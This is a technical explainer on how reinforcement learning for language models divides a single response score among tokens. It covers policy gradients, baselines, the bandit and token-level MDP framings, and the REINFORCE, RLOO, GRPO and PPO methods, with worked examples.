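# Sequence-Level and Token-Level Credit Assignment in Language Model Training, and the Behaviors Each Reinforces

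## Training a language model from one score per response

Credit assignment in language model training is the problem of deciding how much each part of a generated text contributed to the text's score. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When developers train it by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so, they usually give a single score to the whole response, meaning everything the model wrote for a prompt. Training then uses that one score to adjust the probability of every token in the response. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts responses at about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that try to divide the score more finely.

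### The probability of a response

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. This is autoregressive generation: each prediction depends on everything before it. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of the response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

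$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token response whose tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. The symbol $\pi$ stands for policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the product of token probabilities to treat the model as a policy over whole responses in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models.

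Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Training uses this logarithm, so a score for a whole response affects the parameters through one term per token. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much weight to give each term.

### Where the score comes from

For many requests, such as explaining an economic concept, no procedure can check whether the response is right, so developers rely on human judgment, mostly by asking people to compare responses. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four responses because people in early experiments had struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores.

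The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that each response has an underlying score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring response $y_a$ to response $y_b$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_a)}}{e^{r(x,y_a)} + e^{r(x,y_b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 percent chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

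To score new responses, developers fit an explicit reward model to the comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual design as a language model with an added output layer that maps the model's internal state at the last token to one number. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response the person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The labels are noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, trained labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The labels also don't identify which part of a response deserves credit, since a person who prefers one response need not say which sentence led to that choice.

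In mathematics and programming, scores can come from a program that checks answers instead of a reward model. Lambert's example is a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response and awards 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker tests the submitted function against known inputs and outputs. Such a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it doesn't assess how the response arrived at its answer. Reward models and checkers both usually give an outcome reward, which is one score for the finished response. A process reward scores a step or some other part of the response.

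### The objective

The goal of training is a high expected score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In this case it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the current policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows when the policy favors text that is improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes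 this divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model is reliable. It also preserves variety in the output. In their experiments on writing style, people judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The penalty is harder to justify when a checker supplies the score. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) have dropped it because their rewards were less prone to exploitation and they wanted the policy to explore further.

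Unlike the score, the penalty can be divided among tokens, because its log-ratio is a sum of one term per token. InstructGPT's training therefore applied the penalty at each token and the reward model's score only at the end of the response.

### The policy gradient

To improve the policy, training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises the objective fastest. Leave the penalty aside for a moment and fix one prompt. The expected score is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, a sum over every possible response and far too large to compute. The identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ turns its gradient into an average that sampling can estimate:

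$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The training program draws some responses, scores them, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes each response more probable, by an amount proportional to its score. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that restoring the penalty only replaces $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, because the extra term from differentiating the logarithm sums to zero.

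In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. With a checker that awards 1 or 0, right responses push their own probability up and wrong ones do nothing, so the update depends heavily on which responses happened to come up. The remedy is a baseline $b(x)$, an expected score that the program subtracts from the reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

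Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ from each response's score leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response. The subtracted term averages to $b(x) \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

Training makes a sampled response more likely if its score is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. If a policy solves a problem a quarter of the time and the baseline is 0.25, a right response gets a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. If it solves the problem nine times in ten and the baseline is 0.9, the weights are +0.10 and −0.90, so the less likely outcome always moves the parameters more. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the weights are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. According to Lambert, many developers therefore keep only problems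 that the starting model solves in 20 to 80 percent of attempts.

The quantity that $r(x,y) - b(x)$ estimates is the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the policy's average from the same state. In the standard notation, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected final score from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected final score once the policy has taken action $a$ there. The action can be a whole response or a single token, and much of what follows in the theory turns on that choice.

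The derivation also assumed that the responses came from the policy being trained. Training is on-policy when this holds and off-policy when the responses come from another policy, such as an earlier version of the same model. In off-policy training, the plain average needs a correction to estimate the right gradient. Wang and colleagues treat offline training, which uses a fixed dataset collected beforehand, as a separate case. Usage varies, and Lambert points out that writers on preference training often call data on-policy if it came from the same edition of the model, such as the checkpoint where preference training started. The distinction also blurs in practice for reasoning models. Their responses vary so much in length that hardware would sit idle waiting for the longest ones, so some developers let generation and updating run out of step, accepting slightly stale data for faster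 training.

### A solution that corrects its own error

In the earlier example of summing the primes below 20, a response might first list 1 as a prime and get 78, then notice that 1 is not a prime, subtract it, and give the final answer 77. The checker gives this response a score of 1. Which of its sentences should training strengthen? The same question arises in practice, where such a solution might run to thousands of tokens, with the mistake and the correction pages apart.

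The definition of advantage gives one answer. Suppose the policy omits 1 from its list in 60 percent of attempts and always reaches 77 in those. In the other 40 percent, it includes 1 but corrects the mistake and reaches 77 in a quarter of those cases. Its expected score at the start is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.70$.

| Sentence in the response | Expected score before | Expected score after | Advantage | Weight from one score per response |
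|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists 1 among the primes | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.45 | +0.30 |
| Adds the list up to 78 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Observes that 1 is not prime | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.75 | +0.30 |
| Subtracts 1 and answers 77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.30 |

By this measure, training should weaken the slip and strongly reinforce the observation that corrected it. A single score with a baseline of 0.70 instead assigns +0.30 to every part of the response, including the slip. The sentences' individual advantages also add up to 0.30, so the single score preserves the total but not how it is divided among the sentences.

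Training averages over many samples, which reduces the damage from that loss. Of the responses that list 1 as a prime, a quarter end well and get +0.30, and three quarters end badly and get −0.70. The average is −0.45, which equals the advantage of the slip. One score per response therefore moves the model in the right direction on average, but any single sample is noisy and often moves it in the wrong direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the approach as simple and scalable but notes that, in a long response, it remains hard to know which tokens were responsible.

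Training on one score per response often reinforces wrong steps and discourages correct ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had every reasoning step judged separately. Of the 388 solutions with the right final answer, half contained at least one wrong step. Wrong steps made up 18.2 percent of all steps in right-answer solutions, and correct steps made up 49.9 percent of those in wrong-answer solutions. These figures count mislabeled steps in individual samples, and part of the error cancels when samples are averaged. Correct steps also aren't always useful, since a true but irrelevant remark has an advantage of zero.

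It is also unclear whether training should punish every error. An advantage depends on what the policy would do next, so if a policy always corrected a certain error, making that error would not lower its expected reward. Rewarding only correct answers would then leave the habit in place. But punishing errors directly can discourage the trial and error by which a model finds solutions to hard problems. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) proposes penalizing wrong passages inside correct solutions, strongly on problems the model already solves reliably and weakly on those it mostly fails.

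The expected scores in the table aren't available during training, so an algorithm has to estimate them or do without them. REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) does without them. In its usual form for language models, it multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token in a response by the same number, the response's score minus a baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization, 2017) trains a second model, called the value function or critic, to predict the final score from the unfinished response, and limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. DPO (direct preference optimization, 2023) uses no explicit reward model and no sampling during training. It trains the policy on pairs of responses to increase the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, compared with the same ratio under the reference model.

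## The whole response or the single token as the action

The advantage of an action depends on what counts as a state and what counts as an action, which researchers define in two ways. In the contextual bandit framing, the policy receives the prompt, chooses a whole response as a single action, and gets one reward. In the token-level MDP (Markov decision process), the policy chooses one token at a time, and each choice leads to a new state. The table follows the formal definition in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024).

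| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt $x$ | The text so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ |
| Action | The whole response $y$ | The next token $y_t$ |
| Transition | None: the episode ends after one action | Append the token: $s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t})$, with certainty |
| Reward | $r(x,y)$ | 0 at every token before the last, $r(x,y)$ at the last |

In the bandit formulation, the model makes one choice among all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2500}$ responses of 500 tokens. In the MDP formulation, the model makes 500 choices, each among 100,000 tokens. MDPs usually also include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Language model training almost always sets it to 1, because the score applies to the whole response and, as Lambert argues, there is no principled reason to give early tokens less credit.

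Developers often mix the two framings in one training run. Rafailov and colleagues point out that standard PPO training fits its reward model to comparisons of whole responses, as in a bandit problem, and then trains the value function and the policy token by token.

### Why both framings give the same gradient

For one sampled response, the REINFORCE estimate in the bandit framing is

$$g_{\text{bandit}} = \big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

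In the token framing, the weight on each token is its return $G_t$, the sum of the rewards from position $t$ to the end, minus the baseline:

$$g_{\text{token}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(G_t - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

All the reward arrives at the last token and nothing discounts it, so $G_t = r(x,y)$ at every position. The common factor then comes out of the sum. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its token log-probabilities, what remains is the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$:

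$$g_{\text{token}} = \big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = g_{\text{bandit}}.$$

The two estimates are equal for every response, so they have the same mean and variance. In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) withdrew an earlier statement that treating tokens as separate actions makes the estimate noisier. Under either framing, the variance can grow with the square of the response's length $T$, because the gradient sums $T$ terms that may be correlated.

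The sequence-level and token-level gradient estimates differ when some reward arrives before the end of the response. The token-level return at position $t$ leaves out rewards from earlier positions, which token $t$ could not have influenced, and Jang notes that this lowers the variance. The KL penalty is a reward of this kind. Some implementations sum it over the response and subtract the total from the score, while PPO usually applies each token's penalty at that token. Both methods give the same average gradient.

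Averaging over samples also brings in the action value $Q(s_t, y_t)$. Because it is an expected final score, it can stand in for the score in the average:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q(s_t, y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

A single score per response thus estimates a gradient in which each token has its own weight. In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved that this holds even if each token has its own unobserved reward, as long as the response's score is the sum of those rewards. Rewards from before position $t$ do not depend on the token at $t$, so they act like a baseline and average out. He, Xia and colleagues conclude that methods with one score per response can model token-level information. They require only that the gradient estimate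 be unbiased, which is a weak test because it leaves open how many samples are needed for an accurate average.

The framings part once the data are stale. Training on responses from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ requires an importance ratio, the probability of the sample under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Write $\rho_t$ for this ratio at token $t$. The essay *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* sets the two resulting objectives side by side:

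$$L_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\Big(\prod_{t} \rho_t\Big)\, r(x,y)\Big], \qquad L_{\text{tok}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{t} \rho_t\, r(x,y)\Big].$$

At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the two gradients are equal, but they diverge as the policy changes. If each token of a 1,000-token response has become 1 percent more probable, the product of the ratios is about 21,000, and that one response can outweigh the rest of the batch. $L_{\text{seq}}$ has the right average, but its variance grows exponentially with length. $L_{\text{tok}}$ has lower variance but is biased, because it corrects for the choice of each token but not for changes in which unfinished texts the policy reaches or how it would continue them. The bias is small while the two policies stay close, which clipping is meant to ensure. The classical bounds on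 this error grow with the square of the length, according to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, so they guarantee little for long responses.

### Four choices behind two labels

"Sequence-level" and "token-level" can both accurately describe the same algorithm, because researchers apply the labels to different parts of it. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the standard deviation. Lambert places GRPO with the bandit methods because all the tokens of a response share one advantage. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls GRPO's objective token-level because each token has its own importance ratio.

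The labels "sequence-level" and "token-level" cover at least four decisions: which unit receives a reward, which has its own advantage, which has its own importance ratio, and which the loss is averaged over. The table shows the usual form of five methods, including GSPO, introduced by Zheng and colleagues, which is similar to GRPO but uses one importance ratio for the whole response.

| Method | Unit of reward | Unit with its own advantage | Unit of the importance ratio | Unit of loss averaging |
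|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Response | Response | None (fresh samples) | Responses, after summing over tokens |
| GRPO | Response | Response | Token | Tokens within each response, then responses |
| GSPO | Response | Response | Response | Responses |
| PPO | Response, plus a KL penalty at each token | Token | Token | Often tokens within each response, then responses |
| DPO | Preference between two responses | None: one weight per pair, positive for the preferred response and negative for the other | None | Pairs, after summing over tokens |

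Some entries vary by implementation. Many PPO programs, for instance, divide a response's loss by its length, although Lambert notes that the formal derivation does not include this step. DPO's probability ratio compares the policy with the reference model to define a reward, and does not correct for stale samples.

Developers can make the four choices separately. Zheng and colleagues describe a version of GSPO that keeps one ratio per response but allows a different advantage for every token. Of the methods in the table, only PPO tries to estimate a separate advantage for each token, so only PPO attempts credit assignment within a response in the strict sense. The choices in the last two columns still affect how much each token counts. Under GRPO, the gradient for a token whose ratio has risen to 1.2 gets 20 percent more weight than the gradient for a neighbor with the same advantage and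 a ratio of 1. Averaging within each response gives a token in a short response more weight than one in a long response.

### True credit

To judge any of these methods, one needs to know what the right credit would have been. In the token-level MDP, the true credit of a token is its advantage, $Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$. The state value is the average of the action values over the tokens the policy might write next, so the same quantity has a second reading:

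$$A(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[\,Q(s_t, y_t) - Q(s_t, y')\,\big].$$

The credit for the token at position $t$ is the expected difference in final score between two versions of the response. Both start with the same text before $t$, but one keeps the original token and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the policy. The policy then finishes both versions. Zhang traces the idea to "difference rewards" in older reinforcement learning research, which compare what happened with what would have happened under some default action.

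Appending a token has only one possible result, so the value of writing $y_t$ is the value of the longer text, and the token's credit is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. For the last token, the final score replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. Adding up the credits of all the tokens cancels the intermediate values and leaves $r(x,y) - V(x)$. This is why the sentence advantages in the earlier table about primes added up to the weight from the single score.

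Two tokens are enough to show the problem. Suppose a policy writes two letters, choosing A or B with equal probability each time, and the response scores 1 if the first letter is A and 0 otherwise. The expected score is 0.5 before the first letter, then 1 after an A or 0 after a B, and the second letter doesn't change it. The first letter therefore gets a credit of +0.5 if it is A or −0.5 if it is B, and the second gets none.

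| Response | Score | Weight on both letters from one score | True credit, first letter | True credit, second letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A token's credit depends on what replaces it. Replacing A with B in the first position lowers the score by 1, but A's credit is only 0.5 because it is measured against a fresh draw from the policy, which would be A again half the time.

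The unearned weight adds noise to the update. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each decision, its preference for A over B. At even odds, a small increase in that number raises the log-probability of A by half as much and lowers that of B equally. REINFORCE multiplies this slope by the weight from the score. Each of the four responses pushes the first-place preference by +0.25. The second-place preference after an A gets +0.25 from AA and −0.25 from AB. These pushes cancel on average, but in a batch of 100 responses the average push on that preference typically differs from zero by about 0.018. This error is small beside 0.25, but a real response has thousands of such irrelevant choices, and they all affect the same parameters.

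A baseline that depended on the text so far would remove this error. With a baseline of 1 after an A and 0 after a B, the weight on the second letter is zero in all four responses. PPO trains its critic to estimate such a baseline.

### The argument that the MDP is empty

Some researchers deny that the token-level framing adds anything. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues made an early version of this argument, applied to training on human preferences, in *Back to Basics* (2024). They argued that because each token changes the text in a fully predictable way and the reward model scores only the finished response, the problem reduces to a bandit with two states, the prompt and the finished response, and nothing in between needs to be modeled.

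Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, extended the argument to reasoning models. They identify two assumptions in the usual formulation. The first is that a state is just the list of actions that led to it. The second is that the only reward comes at the end and the algorithm spreads it evenly over the tokens. Under these assumptions, they argue, writing tokens builds one large action, and the model never moves through an environment as a robot or game player does. They conclude that GRPO amounts to filtered supervised fine-tuning, since it samples responses, checks them, and makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less so.

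Samineni and colleagues describe GRPO largely fairly, but their conclusion about the MDP does not follow. In the two-letter example, transitions are certain and the only reward comes at the end, yet the unfinished responses "A" and "B" have expected scores of 1 and 0. We know what the text will be after a given token, but not which tokens the policy will write next, so unfinished responses can differ widely in their chance of success. Of the assumptions the paper lists, only spreading the reward evenly across tokens erases these differences, and the algorithm's designers chose to do that when the task did not require it.

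The differences can also be measured. Zhang describes VinePPO, a method that stops at chosen points in a response, samples several continuations from each point and uses their average score as the value of the unfinished text. Predictable transitions make this easier, because feeding the same text back to the model restores an earlier state. But when the chance of success is near one half, estimating it with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 continuations, so measuring every position of a 10,000-token response that precisely would take a million.

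The case for the bandit framing is stronger as practical advice. Ahmadian and colleagues compared REINFORCE with a version that used a critic to learn a separate baseline for each unfinished response. GPT-4 preferred REINFORCE's summaries to the reference summaries in 70.7 percent of comparisons, and the other method's in 70.4 percent. On dialogue, REINFORCE's win rate was 37.9 percent compared with 36.4 percent using one base model, and 55.3 percent compared with 52.3 percent using another. Modeling partial responses brought no benefit in these tests. But the second model's dialogue responses averaged fewer than 50 tokens, so there were few tokens to divide credit among. The results also don't show whether all tokens mattered equally or the critic failed to learn which ones mattered.

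The experiments by Samineni and colleagues are less directly relevant. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they trained Qwen3-8B to 92.1 percent accuracy with GRPO, 91.8 percent with PPO and 91.5 percent with filtered fine-tuning on right and wrong responses. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a smaller model reached 71.4 percent with GRPO and 65.9 percent with filtered fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that raises the probability of right responses and lowers that of wrong ones is close to REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1, so the similar results are unsurprising. GRPO and filtered fine-tuning also give every token in a response the same credit, so comparing them cannot show whether finer credit would help. The PPO result is more relevant, but GSM8K solutions are short and all three methods scored above 90 percent.

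### When credit can be identified

Even with unlimited computing power, a researcher can measure credit only under certain conditions. Zhang states them for a general unit $u$, which may be a token, a reasoning step or an action such as a call to a search engine. Let $a$ be what the model did at $u$, $q$ a rule for choosing a replacement $a'$, and $\rho$ the procedure for finishing and scoring both versions. The credit is

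$$\Delta_u(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(\text{with } a) - R(\text{with } a') \;\big|\; \text{same state before } u,\; a' \sim q,\; \rho\,\big],$$

where $R$ is the final score. If the replacement comes from the policy itself and the policy finishes both versions, this is the advantage. Other replacements and other ways of finishing define other quantities, so a figure for "credit" has no clear meaning until its author has specified both.

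The average difference over repeated trials is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_u$ if the experimenter restores exactly the same state before trying each action, if both actions are possible in that state and mean the same thing in every trial, and if both branches use the same later policy, stopping point, scoring rule and treatment of randomness. A researcher who cannot restore the state must rely on records of past runs, which requires stronger assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded state, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have turned out, and both actions must sometimes occur.

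Zhang gives an example in which these assumptions fail so badly that the records do not determine even the sign of the credit. In concrete terms, suppose a server is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and the log does not show which. The model always issues the command whose number matches the state, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce this log:

- Command 1 works in both states, and command 0 works only in state 0. Choosing command 1 over command 0 then raises the chance of success from one half to 1, a credit of +1/2.
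- Command 0 works in both states, and command 1 works only in state 1. The same choice then lowers the chance of success from 1 to one half, a credit of −1/2.

In both worlds, every run in the log has the same text history, one of the two commands, and a success. The two commands also occur in the same proportions, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two worlds. Recording the server's state would not be enough either, because only one command ever occurs in each state. Someone would have to put the server in a known state and try the command that the log never shows in that state.

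This difficulty mostly does not arise when an automatic checker scores a single written response. The model's next-token probabilities depend on the visible text, and the checker uses only that text, so feeding the text back restores the state. The match is not exact, because reprocessing a text can give slightly different probabilities from continuing the original computation, and Zhang recommends running identical branches several times to measure this noise. The difficulty becomes serious when a model acts on websites or files that its log only partly describes. For both kinds of task, Zhang treats the output of a critic or an AI judge as a prediction of credit, which needs checking against actual continuations or interventions before anyone relies on it as a measurement.

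## REINFORCE-style methods: one advantage for every token

REINFORCE and the methods built on it do not train a critic. They compute one advantage for each response, equal to its score minus a baseline, and weight every token in the response by that advantage. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the baseline and how they handle the policy drifting from the one that generated the responses.

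### Three update rules

Suppose the policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and lengths $T_1, \dots, T_G$. On fresh samples, the update is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

The hat marks the advantage as an estimate. The advantage has no token index, so the tokens in the opening phrase, the decisive step and the closing remark all get the same value. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) states this as a theorem about GRPO.

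The three rules for the advantage are

$$\hat A_i^{\text{REINFORCE}} = r_i - b, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j, \qquad \hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

For REINFORCE, Ahmadian and colleagues give the average of all rewards so far in training as an easily computed choice of $b$. That baseline is the same for every prompt, so on an easy prompt nearly every response gets a positive weight. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. It leaves out the response's own score because the proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged requires the baseline to be independent of the response. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the whole group's mean score $\bar r$ from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$.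 The original version also divides each response's sum over tokens by its length, which affects how long responses become.

If a group of eight responses has two right (score 1) and six wrong (score 0), RLOO's baseline is 1/7 for a right response, since one of the other seven is right, and 2/7 for a wrong one, since two of the other seven are right. GRPO uses the same mean (0.25) and standard deviation (0.433) for all eight responses.

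| Rule | Every token of a right response | Every token of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, running average of 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| RLOO | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| Group mean, no division | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Subtracting the group mean gives RLOO's advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, here 7/8, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates for the smaller advantage. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large-scale training system, lists RLOO with that factor included.

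GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) explains that with right-or-wrong scores, the advantages depend only on the share $q$ of right responses, and equal $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ for a right response and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ for a wrong one. He et al. liken this kind of normalization to rescaling the learning rate. The comparison is fair for a single prompt, but under GRPO each prompt gets its own rate. The division doubles the advantages when four of eight responses are right and triples them when only one is, so prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves get relatively more weight.

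### Does uniform credit reward bad tokens?

Critics often object that these rules reinforce whatever appears in a successful response. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that "every single token gets upweighted" when an attempt succeeds, including those from wrong approaches tried along the way. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw." Mishra and colleagues write that when a response succeeds because of one correct step, its irrelevant preamble and filler are reinforced as much as that step.

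That is an accurate description of one sample. It is misleading about the average update, which is what training approximates. Fix the text before position $t$, write it as $s_t$, and suppose the choice at $t$ is irrelevant, meaning that every possible next token leads to the same expected score $V(s_t)$. The expected contribution of that position is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, s_t\big] = \big(V(s_t)-b\big)\sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid s_t) = 0.$$

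The sum is zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

In the earlier two-letter example, the second letter gets a weight of +0.5 after every A, although it doesn't affect the score. The updates to the second letter still cancel, because reinforcing either option makes the other less likely.

The updates also cancel when A and B aren't equally likely. Suppose the policy writes A in the second position nine times in ten. Each A then raises the preference for A by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and each B lowers it by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so nine increases offset one decrease. A common filler word is therefore reinforced more often than its rare alternatives, but by proportionally less each time.

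The update for a whole group shows the same thing from another side. With right-or-wrong scores and the group mean as baseline, it simplifies to

$$g = q(1-q)\,\big(\bar h_{\text{right}} - \bar h_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $\bar h_{\text{right}}$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the right responses and $\bar h_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average over the wrong ones. Training follows the difference between successes and failures, and preamble that is equally common in both tends to drop out of it.

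A wrong alley of the kind Karpathy describes gets a negative push on average if it lowers the chance of success, as the slip in the earlier table about primes did. If it only wastes tokens, without changing the chance of success, its average push is zero, as it would be under perfect token-level credit.

Mishra and colleagues also warn of a bias in tasks with several turns and rewards along the way, where GRPO keeps subtracting the score expected at the start of the task. The error grows with each turn and makes the advantage a poor estimate of any one action's credit. But the error depends only on what happened before the action, so by the argument above its average effect on the gradient is zero.

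Giving every token the same credit is therefore noisy but unbiased when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. This holds exactly for RLOO. When scores are right-or-wrong, GRPO without the division by length multiplies each prompt's expected update by a positive number, which changes the relative weight of prompts but not the direction of each prompt's expected update.

An irrelevant habit can still drift in a particular run even if its average update is zero. Random changes from one batch alter the policy that generates the next, and the score does not push the habit back toward its original frequency, although a KL penalty does. The zero average also covers only the token position's own contribution to the update. All positions share the model's parameters, so a word that helps in some contexts may become more common in others where it makes no difference.

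### How the noise grows with length

On fresh samples, each token's gradient term averages to zero given the text before it. Terms at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Scores lie within fixed limits, so multiplying the sum by the advantage cannot change this growth rate. The variance of a response's update grows at most in proportion to its length $T$, and the typical error grows with $\sqrt{T}$. (Growth with $T^2$, mentioned earlier, is the looser limit for terms that may be correlated.)

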